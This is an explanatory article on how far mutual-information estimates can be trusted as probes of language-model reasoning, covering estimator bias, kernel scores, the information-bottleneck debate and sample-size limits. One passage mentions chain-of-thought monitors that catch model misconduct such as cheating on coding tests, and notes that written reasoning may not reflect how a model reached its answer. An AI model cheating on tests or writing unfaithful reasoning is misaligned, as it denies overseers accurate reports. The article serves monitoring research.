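# How far mutual-information estimates can be trusted as probes of language-model reasoning

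## What is a mutual-information score, and why compute one for model reasoning?

Mutual information (MI), a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Since about 2024, researchers have applied it to the reasoning of large language models. They compute a score from a model's internal states or output probabilities, then use it to find which reasoning steps matter or to check whether the model's written reasoning is related to its answer. Nobody can calculate the exact MI outside toy problems, so the published scores are estimates, and some of them estimate a substitute for MI.

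### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, either the most likely or a random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so anyone with full access to the model can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer after a particular piece of reasoning.

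The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector of usually several thousand numbers. The last layer's hidden state determines the next-token probabilities. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) examined three models with 28, 32 and 48 layers. In models of that size, a 500-token piece of reasoning produces between 14,000 and 24,000 hidden states, which nobody can read directly.

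A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Models solve many mathematical and coding problems better when they write one. Researchers can stop a chain partway to see which answer the model is most likely to give at that point. In the simple method that *STEP* (2026) describes, they cut the chain after some step, append the words "Final Answer:", run the model once, and read off the probabilities of the candidate answers.

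### Entropy, mutual information and a worked example

The surprisal of an event with probability p is −ln p. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and rarer events have more. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is the average surprisal of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y, on average, after one learns X. MI is the reduction:

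I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It has the same value in both directions and is never negative. It equals zero only when the two variables are independent.

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question many times, and its chain of thought opens sometimes with "Since" and sometimes with "But". The joint probabilities are:

| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Since" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
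| Opens with "But" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Before seeing the opening, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the answer. Afterwards, one answer has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats. The MI between opening and answer is the difference, 0.368 nats.

That figure describes the whole table. For a single case there is a separate quantity, pointwise mutual information, equal to ln[p(y|x)/p(y)]. When the chain opens with "Since" and the answer is "yes", the pointwise score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. When it opens with "Since" and the answer is "no", the score is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609, because the opening pointed the wrong way. Nine cases in ten are of the favourable sort, and 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 brings back the MI of 0.368. As *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) notes,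 pointwise values can be negative, while their average over the full distribution cannot. (A reader who wants a slower introduction can turn to Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, but should ignore the stray minus sign in its definitions of both quantities.)

Mutual information is a property of a distribution, so a score for one token in one chain of thought is mutual information only if it is averaged over a set of cases. Otherwise it is a pointwise score or some other quantity.

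The example also shows that a model can become more certain without becoming more correct. Suppose the right answer is "yes". Both openings cut the entropy of the answer by 0.368 nats, but "Since" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, while "But" lowers it to 0.1. On average, the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.51. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of case to prove that a drop in a model's uncertainty about its answer does not by itself imply progress towards the truth.

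### Conditioning and processing

Researchers studying a model's reasoning usually want to know what one step adds to the steps before it. Conditional mutual information (MI), written I(X;Y|Z), measures this as the average information that X and Y share beyond what Z supplies. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) defines the information gain of step j as the conditional MI between the right answer and the reasoning up to step j, given the reasoning up to step j−1. If the reasoning up to step j contains the full text of the reasoning up to step j−1, this gain equals the average rise in ln p(right answer) from adding step j.

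Another result constrains what any such score can find. The data-processing inequality applies when Z depends on X only through Y, and it states that Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. The proof in Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, takes a few lines. Expand the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

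The last term is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). In the example above, suppose a clerk records the opening word and gets it wrong one time in ten. The clerk's notes carry 0.222 nats of information about the answer, compared with 0.368 for the word itself, and no later analysis of the notes can recover the difference.

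A trained language model computes everything from its prompt and, where it samples, from random draws that are independent of the right answer. No hidden state can therefore hold more information about the right answer than the prompt does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this inequality among the properties of information theory that clash with intuitions about machine learning. Later layers are useful because they put information into a form that is easier to use, but MI does not measure ease of use.

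### From a definition to an estimate

Calculating MI requires the full joint distribution, but in practice researchers have only samples, so they use an estimator, a rule that computes an approximate value from a finite sample. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average value and the true value, and its variance is how widely its results scatter from one sample to the next. Repeating the estimate on new samples reveals variance but not bias, because the results may all be wrong in the same direction.

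The obvious estimator of MI counts how often each pair of values occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula, but it is biased. Suppose two independent fair coins are tossed together twice. Their true MI is zero. One time in four, both coins land differently on the second toss than on the first, so they look perfectly linked and the estimate is 0.693 nats. Otherwise the estimate is zero, which makes the average 0.173 nats. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that MI is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so even unbiased estimates of the probabilities produce a biased estimate of MI. They regard bias as typically a worse problem than variance.

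### Three kinds of score

Research on model reasoning uses three main kinds of score, which differ in their inputs and in how closely they follow the definition of MI.

| Kind of score | Inputs | What one computes | What users take it to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel score | Hidden states along the chain; hidden states of the correct answer | Whether items that lie close together in one set of vectors also do so in the other | Which tokens carry information about the correct answer |
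| Trained estimator | Many paired samples, such as partial chains with their correct answers | A bound on MI, or a gain in predictive accuracy, from a neural network trained for the purpose | How much a step adds, or what a representation retains |
| Output-probability score | The model's own probabilities for its output, given different chains | The log of the output's probability under its own chain, relative to an average over chains | How closely the written reasoning is tied to the output |

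The best-known kernel score comes from Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They take the last-layer hidden state at each token the model generates, feed the correct answer into the model separately to get its hidden state, and compute the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) between the two. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two vectors, here from 1 for identical vectors down towards 0 for distant ones. With n samples, the formula is tr(K H L H)/(n−1)², where K and L are the tables of pairwise similarities for the two variables, H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. Qian and colleagues chose HSIC because MI is hard to compute for high-dimensional vectors. It measures dependence, but not in nats. They report that the score jumps at a few tokens, often words such as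 "Wait" and "Hmm", and they call these jumps MI peaks. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same method to compare a model that corrects its own mistake on a competition problem with one that does not. Yauw and colleagues apply a recalibrated version to four kinds of task.

Trained estimators aim at MI itself. The common design trains a network, the critic, to give high values T(x,y) to genuine pairs and low values to mismatched ones. For any critic,

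I(X;Y) ≥ E_pairs[T] − ln E_mismatched[e^T]

where E stands for an average over pairs of that type, and the best possible critic turns the inequality into an equality. Training therefore pushes the right-hand side up towards the MI. Researchers call such methods variational, because they search over a family of functions. MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE are three estimators of this family that Abdelaleem and colleagues compare.

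Ton and colleagues instead train a "supervisor" language model to predict the correct answer from a partial chain. In one test, they asked Llama-3-8B to work out 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the estimated information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The gain was smallest where the model failed most, though the easiest step did not have the largest gain. On a set of mathematics solutions that human annotators had graded step by step, the gain averaged 0.168 for good steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. Although true conditional MI cannot be negative, the estimate can be, because it averages over a selected group of steps and relies on the supervisor's approximate probabilities.

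Mutual-information scores can be computed from a model's output probabilities without an extra network. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have the model write 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. They take the log-probability of an output given the chain that led to it, and subtract the log of the output's average probability across all 16 chains. This gives one pointwise score per response, which is high when the output was much more likely after its own chain than after the model's chains in general.

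### Why researchers want such scores

One reason to compute a mutual-information score is to save money. Finding out which steps of a solution are sound usually means paying people to judge each one, and Ton and colleagues present information gain as a way to avoid that expense. The saving depends on the method. Ton and colleagues' supervisor model and the kernel score still need the correct final answers, while the score of Anwar and colleagues needs neither correct answers nor graded steps.

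A mutual-information score can also provide evidence that the text alone does not. Yauw and colleagues probe hidden states because anyone can read a chain of thought, but the computation behind it is opaque. Anwar and colleagues cite several studies which found that written reasoning often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer, and one which argues that it tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. This matters because some developers rely on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors, which read the model's reasoning to detect misconduct such as cheating on a coding test. If a score showed whether the text and the behaviour were connected, developers could use it to decide when such monitoring is worthwhile.

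### Four things "trust" can mean

Whether to trust a score depends on the claim it is used to support. Four claims are common, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Value* is the claim that the score, measured in nats, is correct. It matters when a researcher compares the score with a theoretical bound or reports that a step supplies half of the available information.

*Ranking* is the claim that the estimates are in the right order, for example that one reasoning step carries more information than another, or one model more than another. An estimator that always returned half the true MI would still rank correctly, even though its values were wrong. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, found something close to this when they audited trained estimators meant for protein language models, which process amino-acid sequences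 instead of words. On synthetic data with a known MI and thousands of dimensions, the estimators ordered the signals correctly and gave stable results, but materially underestimated the MI. Ranking can also fail. The same researchers had earlier estimated whether one such model loses information about complex interactions between mutations faster than information about simple ones. The first run gave a difference of −0.107. A replication with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign depended on how they paired the evaluation samples.

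*Prediction* is the claim that the score forecasts an outcome, such as whether the final answer will be correct. The score can do this without being an accurate estimate of MI, or an estimate of MI at all. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses only entropy. At each step of a chain, it samples five continuations and measures how much their final answers disagree. Predictive claims are the easiest of the four to check, because one can compare the forecasts directly with the results. But a score that predicts well on one model may not do so on another. Across sixteen models and four sets of problems, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that falling uncertainty did not reliably accompany a rising probability of the right answer in models with only basic training. The link generally grew stronger with further training, but could weaken again on problems too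 hard for the model.

*Cause* is the claim that the score identifies what produces the answer. An MI value alone cannot establish this. In the example of the model that opens with "Since" or "But", the opening may steer the model towards an answer, or the answer may already be fixed before the first word and determine the opening. The table of probabilities is the same in both cases, and so is the MI of 0.368 nats. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about whole chains of thought, which can share information with the output merely because they rationalise it afterwards or contain excerpts from it. Evidence about causes has to come from changing something and observing the effect. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does this by cutting chains short after each sentence and recording when the model's answer stops changing. Later sentences may still score highly on any measure of shared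 information, although the model would have given the same answer without them.

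## Is there a well-defined quantity to estimate inside a trained network?

The mutual information (MI) between a trained network's input and one of its hidden states has an exact value, but that value is usually unhelpful. It is infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and if they come from a finite list, it normally equals the entropy of the list, whatever the network has learned. A finite estimate that changes from layer to layer or token to token therefore reflects something the researcher chose, such as the bin width, the amount of added noise or the kernel.

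### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

A network with fixed weights and no internal randomness is deterministic, so the same input X always produces the same hidden state T. Knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, so for a finite list of inputs H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). If every input on the list has its own hidden state, T is another label for X, and H(T) = H(X). If the n inputs are also equally likely, the MI is then ln n. Training changes the hidden states, but the MI stays the same unless two of them coincide.

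Suppose a continuous input X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and T is a copy of X. If we divide the range into k equal bins and record only which bin each number falls into, the MI between the binned variables is ln k, which is 3.4 nats for 30 bins and 6.9 nats for 1,000. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) explains that the MI of continuous variables is the upper limit of the values that such binnings give. Here ln k grows without bound as k increases, so the MI between X and T is infinite. The same paper proves that the MI is infinite whenever a continuous hidden state is a fixed function of a continuous input.

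Some networks merge inputs. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so two different inputs can produce the same state. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) treats ReLU as a slightly different case with its own difficulties.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers worked this out while debating why deep networks perform well on data they have not seen. According to the information-bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this in a small network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Its tanh activation function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network had to give a yes-or-no label to each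 of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and calculated the mutual information between the binned layer and the input throughout training. The mutual information rose at first, then fell for most of training. They called this fall "compression" and believed it largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

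However, 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 8.32 nats (12 bits), and in a tanh network the exact MI stays at that value throughout. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then varied the set-up. Compression did not appear in ReLU layers. It also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network when they changed only the spacing of the bins, making them narrower near −1 and 1. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest, highest layers lost information, near the very end of training, when their outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same value.

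A single neuron with output tanh(wX), where the weight w grows during training, shows the mechanism. While w is small, the outputs spread across the middle bins. When w is very large, nearly all the outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they fall into the two end bins and the binned estimate drops towards ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Different inputs still give different outputs, so the exact MI is infinite throughout training.

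Saxe and colleagues also found that compression was a poor predictor of generalisation. Some networks compressed but generalised badly, and others generalised well without compressing.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, recalculated the score with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves converged to 8.3 nats. They also found that the binned score measures clustering, because hidden states occupy fewer bins when they gather into groups. The earlier experiments had picked up a real change in the network's geometry rather than a loss of information.

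The bin width determines which clusters the estimate can distinguish. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a case in which the bins are wider than the gaps within a class but narrower than the gaps between classes. The estimated MI between the layer and the label is then about equal to its true value. If the bins are wider than the gaps between classes, most of the data falls into one bin and the estimate is close to zero.

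In a large layer, even very coarse bins may not group any inputs together. Goldfeld and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit recognition network on 10,000 images, using only two bins per neuron. The mutual-information estimate stayed at about ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training, because almost every image had its own combination of bins. A language model's hidden state has thousands of numbers, which allows even more combinations.

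### Language models preserve the question

Language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the finite case applies to them if different prompts lead to different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that they do in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* ("injective" means that no two inputs share an output). Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, with smooth activation functions and a maximum prompt length. If the weights start at random values and go through any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one any two different prompts have different hidden states at their last token.

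The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide, and this probability stays zero during training because gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. Someone could still choose weights that cause a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the model's input).

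Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none in any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among 343 billion pairs in each of two models. Their recovery algorithm tries candidates for each token until one reproduces the stored hidden state. Given the states at every position, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error.

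The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits per number, but a modest number of collisions at 4 bits. Rounding also makes some collisions unavoidable for long prompts. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens. This hardly matters in practice, because a researcher who calculates MI over a few thousand questions only needs those questions to have different hidden states.

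Now suppose that each question has one correct answer. Let Q be the question, A the correct answer and T the hidden state at the question's last token. T identifies Q, and Q determines A, so H(A|T) = 0 and

I(A;T) = H(A) − H(A|T) = H(A)

This is the highest value the MI could have, and the MI reaches it before the model writes any reasoning. For 1,000 equally likely questions with 1,000 different answers, it is 6.91 nats. It stays at 6.91 nats for every later token, because each later hidden state depends on the whole text so far, including the question. It would be the same for a model that got every answer wrong, and also for an untrained model, since the theorem holds for random weights.

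Computed over a set of questions, the exact MI between hidden states and the correct answer is therefore a flat line, so the peaks that Qian and colleagues report must come from some other property of the hidden states. Their kernel score also has an exact value, but that value depends on the kernel. Using output probabilities instead of hidden states does not avoid the problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's full next-token distribution.

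The problem affects trained estimators too. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well a model captures meaning. They estimate the MI between successive layers for the last token of a sequence, then subtract the estimate for a single token that the model reads alone. One of their data sets contains all 303,600 ordered lists of four countries chosen from 25. If different lists have different last-token states in both layers, the exact MI is ln 303,600 = 12.62 nats for the lists and ln 25 = 3.22 nats for a single country. The difference is 9.40 nats for every model, yet their score rose with model size. That variation must come from the estimator, perhaps because it learns the link between layers more easily in some models than in others.

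### What sampled tokens change

When a model samples its tokens, the MI between its hidden states and its own final answer, Y, is neither infinite nor constant, because the question no longer determines Y. Sampling doesn't change the argument about the correct answer, since the hidden states still identify the question.

When a model answers the same question many times, its hidden state at the question's last token is the same in every run, so the MI between that state and Y is zero. As the runs diverge, so do their hidden states, and the MI climbs towards H(Y), which it reaches when the text determines the answer. The earlier example of the model that opens with "Since" or "But" is one such case. The exact MI can jump at one token and barely change at the next, but it cannot fall, because each hidden state identifies all the text before it. A curve that rises to a peak and then drops is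 therefore not tracking this quantity.

Although the exact MI with the correct answer is at its maximum across questions, it is zero within a single question, because fixing the question also makes the correct answer a constant. This affects the information gain that Ton and colleagues define, which conditions on the earlier text. In their arithmetic test, the values of x and y determine every later result. If the earlier text includes those values, each step's exact gain is zero, yet all three of their estimates were positive. The estimates make sense only as a measure of how much each step helps the supervisor model predict the answer.

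### Usable information

Information can be present in a hidden state without being easy to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws this distinction for prompts: only one text could have produced a given set of hidden states, but finding it efficiently is difficult. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the distinction into a definition. They count only the information that a specified class of predictors, V, can extract:

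I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V might contain all linear classifiers, or all neural networks with a given architecture. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprisal about Y that any predictor in the class can achieve with X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without X. The class must include predictors that ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary MI.

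Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has high MI with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. In a one-bit version of this example, the message Y and the key K are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ciphertext C is 0 if Y and K are equal, and 1 if they differ. An observer who sees both C and K could work out Y, so the MI between Y and the pair (C, K) is ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

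An observer restricted to logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability. No choice of weights predicts Y better than a coin toss, so the usable information is zero. Decryption compares C with K and produces a single bit from which logistic regression can predict Y perfectly.

| What the observer receives | MI with the message | Usable by logistic regression | Usable by a small neural network |
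|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext and key | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Decrypted message | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The question already determines the answer, but often in a form that a simple predictor cannot use. As the model works through a chain of thought, the usable information about the answer can increase, much as decrypting a message makes its content readable. This increase is much closer to what researchers mean when they ask which steps matter.

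Computation can therefore increase usable information, although it cannot increase MI, by the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects that description because, it argues, processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Both papers agree that the inequality holds for MI and fails for usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same observation and proposes a different measure, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

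Usable information also depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but, cryptographers assume, practically impossible to reverse. For predictors with realistic computing power, the input of such a function carries far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

### A score for each case, and what it depends on

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, add a version for single cases, which they call pointwise V-information (PVI). With natural logarithms, it is

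PVI(x→y) = ln g′[x](y) − ln g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the best predictor in the class when inputs are available, and g is the best without them. Calculating PVI involves fine-tuning one copy of a model on inputs with their labels and another on blank inputs with the same labels, then comparing the probabilities that the two copies give to the right label in cases held back from training. Like pointwise MI, PVI can be negative, and its average over the distribution is the usable information.

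Ethayarajh and colleagues tested PVI on three language data sets with BERT, an older language model. Examples that BERT classified correctly scored on average 2.1, 2.0 and 1.7 nats higher than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled. PVI also suits reasoning steps, since one can compare the scores before and after a step. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) mentions earlier work that used PVI in a metric for written rationales and found that it captured the expected flow of information in good reasoning chains.

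The drawback is that the result depends on the predictors as well as the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on one about grammatical correctness. The score also depends on the surrounding data, so "That was great!" may score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even with the same class of model.

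The estimate can also fall while accuracy barely changes. In the sentence-pair experiment, usable information was lowest after ten rounds of training, although accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models had started assigning lower probabilities to the correct labels well before they began to choose wrong ones.

### How strong should the predictor be?

Researchers had already argued about this choice in work on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. The usual advice was to keep a probe simple, so that its success would reflect the hidden states and not its ability to learn the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the best available probe, even if it is complex. A probe's average surprisal about a property Y cannot be lower than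 H(Y|T), apart from sampling error, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the MI. The probe with the lowest surprisal gives the tightest bound.

They then showed that if no two sentences have the same hidden states, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about the language, not about BERT. They assumed that no two sentences have the same hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for a different kind of model.

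Pimentel and colleagues' experiments showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, in eleven languages. BERT's hidden states identify the word, so they cannot contain less information about its part of speech than its fastText vector does. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Basque it was lower by 2% of the total entropy. They concluded that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, and named Xu and colleagues' work as a possible attempt to do this.

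The right probe depends on the quantity being estimated. A stronger probe gives a better estimate of MI, but for a deterministic model the MI is known in advance. With enough power and training data, a probe could solve the original question, so its score would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning. Anyone measuring usable information should fix the class of predictors beforehand, based on the claim being tested. Linear predictors suit a claim that the model represents something in a simple form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that they may find little in a hidden state that encodes its target in a highly nonlinear way. For a claim about what a chain-of-thought monitor could learn, the natural class is models like the monitor.

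### Declaring the noise

To keep using MI, a researcher can add noise to the hidden states T, or round them, and report how much. The MI between the input X and a noisy version of T is finite and well defined. It roughly equals the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable at that noise level. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that MI cannot distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones, and proposed adding a little noise to fix this. Saxe and colleagues objected that the networks in the experiments had no noise or bins.

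Saxe and colleagues describe two problems with adding noise only for the analysis. The measured MI can be higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, because the noise added to the earlier layer never reaches the later one. It also depends on scale. Suppose a neuron multiplies a normally distributed input with variance 1 by w, and the researcher adds normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the output. The MI between the input and the noisy output is ½ ln(1 + w²), or 0.347 nats when w = 1. Dividing w by ten and multiplying the next layer's weight by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers the measured MI to 0.005 nats.

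Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the first of these effects by making the noise part of the network. They added it to every hidden neuron during both training and use, so that it carried through to later layers. Small amounts did little harm to their digit recogniser, which made about 50 errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5. Some of the noisy networks did compress, and the compression tracked the clustering of their hidden states.

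Their estimator has a proven error bound, but the number of samples the bound requires grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For the small network from the original dispute, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

A language model in ordinary use has no such noise. It rounds its numbers, but the tests with 8-bit hidden states suggest that realistic rounding is usually too fine to give different prompts the same hidden state, so the MI stays at its constant value. A researcher must therefore choose a coarser scale and justify it, for example by showing that smaller differences don't affect the model's output. Kernel methods involve a similar choice. One of Saxe and colleagues' estimators assumes Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 and applies a Gaussian function to the distances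 between hidden states, so the assumed noise level sets the kernel's bandwidth.

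## How much data does a mutual-information estimate need?

A few hundred samples can be enough to estimate the mutual information (MI) between variables with hundreds of dimensions, provided the dependence between them is simple. Without assumptions about the dependence, even billions of samples cannot guarantee that a large estimate reflects a large MI.

Both statements apply to independent samples. Suppose a model answers 500 questions and writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each. That produces 250,000 hidden states per layer. But if the other variable is the correct answer, there are only 500 independent pairs, because all the tokens in a chain share one question and one answer.

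### Counting in bins

Suppose a researcher sorts hidden states into 100 bins and wants their MI with an answer that takes one of ten values. Statisticians call the frequency-counting estimator from the earlier coin example the plug-in estimator. When the variables are independent, its average error with N samples is approximately

bias ≈ (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / 2N nats

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible values. This follows from a standard result about tables of counts. Under independence, 2N times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and the mean of that distribution is its number of degrees of freedom, (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1).

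With 2,000 samples, the bias is 99 × 9 / 4,000 = 0.22 nats, even though the bins contain no information about the answer. The standard deviation is only 0.011 nats, so the estimate would look precise but be about twenty standard deviations above the true value of zero.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this bias. It works when each cell of the table is expected to contain several samples. The example has 1,000 cells and an average of two samples per cell, which is already too few. If all the cells are equally likely, the true bias is about 0.26 nats, so the correction leaves about 0.04 nats of it. With 10,000 bins, the formula gives a bias of 22.5 nats, which is impossible because the MI cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Most samples are then alone in their bins, so each bin seems to determine the answer, and the uncorrected estimate rises towards 2.30 nats.

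It takes less data to find out whether the MI is zero than to measure it. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples a test needs to distinguish independent variables from variables with an MI of at least ε. If the variables have d and m possible values, with d at least as large as m, the requirement is the smaller of

d^(3/4) m^(1/4) / ε  and  d^(2/3) m^(1/3) / ε^(4/3)

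up to constant and logarithmic factors. For ten answers and ε = 0.1, going from 100 bins to 10,000 multiplies the requirement by about 32, although the table has 100 times as many cells. A researcher who only needs to know whether a score differs from chance can therefore afford finer bins than one who needs its value.

### What no estimator can guarantee

An estimator could report a lower bound that the true MI almost certainly exceeds, rather than a best guess. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a bound cannot be large if it has to hold for every distribution. Suppose a bound computed from N samples, where N is at least 50, is correct with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution. Then, for every distribution, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96.

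MI cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so the proof only needs to show that a sample of size N cannot establish that an entropy is large. It starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible values and constructs a second one that is hard to distinguish from it by sampling. The second distribution keeps the kN² most likely values, where k is a constant, and replaces all the others with kN² equally likely values that have the same total probability. It has 2kN² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

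In N draws from either distribution, the rare values almost never appear twice, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. The two distributions therefore produce the same patterns of repeated values, and the estimator uses only these patterns. A correct bound must stay below ln(2kN²) for the impostor, so it also stays below ln(2kN²) for the original, however large the original's entropy is.

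McAllester and Stratos also derive a limit of ln N for a different setting, which they call "arguably awkward". In it, the estimator uses the exact joint distribution but has only samples of each variable on its own.

The two limits can give very different minimum sample sizes. Suppose there are 100 independent pairs of normally distributed coordinates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair. Each pair contributes −½ ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.144 nats, so the total is 14.4 nats. Under the ln N limit, certifying that value takes at least about e^14.4, or 1.8 million, samples. The limit of 2 ln N + 5 rules out only samples smaller than about 110. Neither limit establishes how many samples would be enough. Larger values are impractical to certify even under the weaker limit, which requires at least 4 × 10^20 samples for 100 nats.

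The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate can be accurate without a guarantee. If the researcher in the example knows that the data are normal and which coordinates belong together, she can estimate the 100 correlations from 1,000 samples and convert them to MI. Her estimate is on average 0.05 nats too high, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is excellent for a true value of 14.4. This does not contradict the theorem, because her method would fail badly on other distributions, and she would get no warning.

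Her estimate is accurate because she knows that the data are normal and which coordinates belong together. Without knowing the pairing, she would have to estimate all 10,000 correlations between the two sets, and her estimate from the same 1,000 samples would be about 5.6 nats too high on average.

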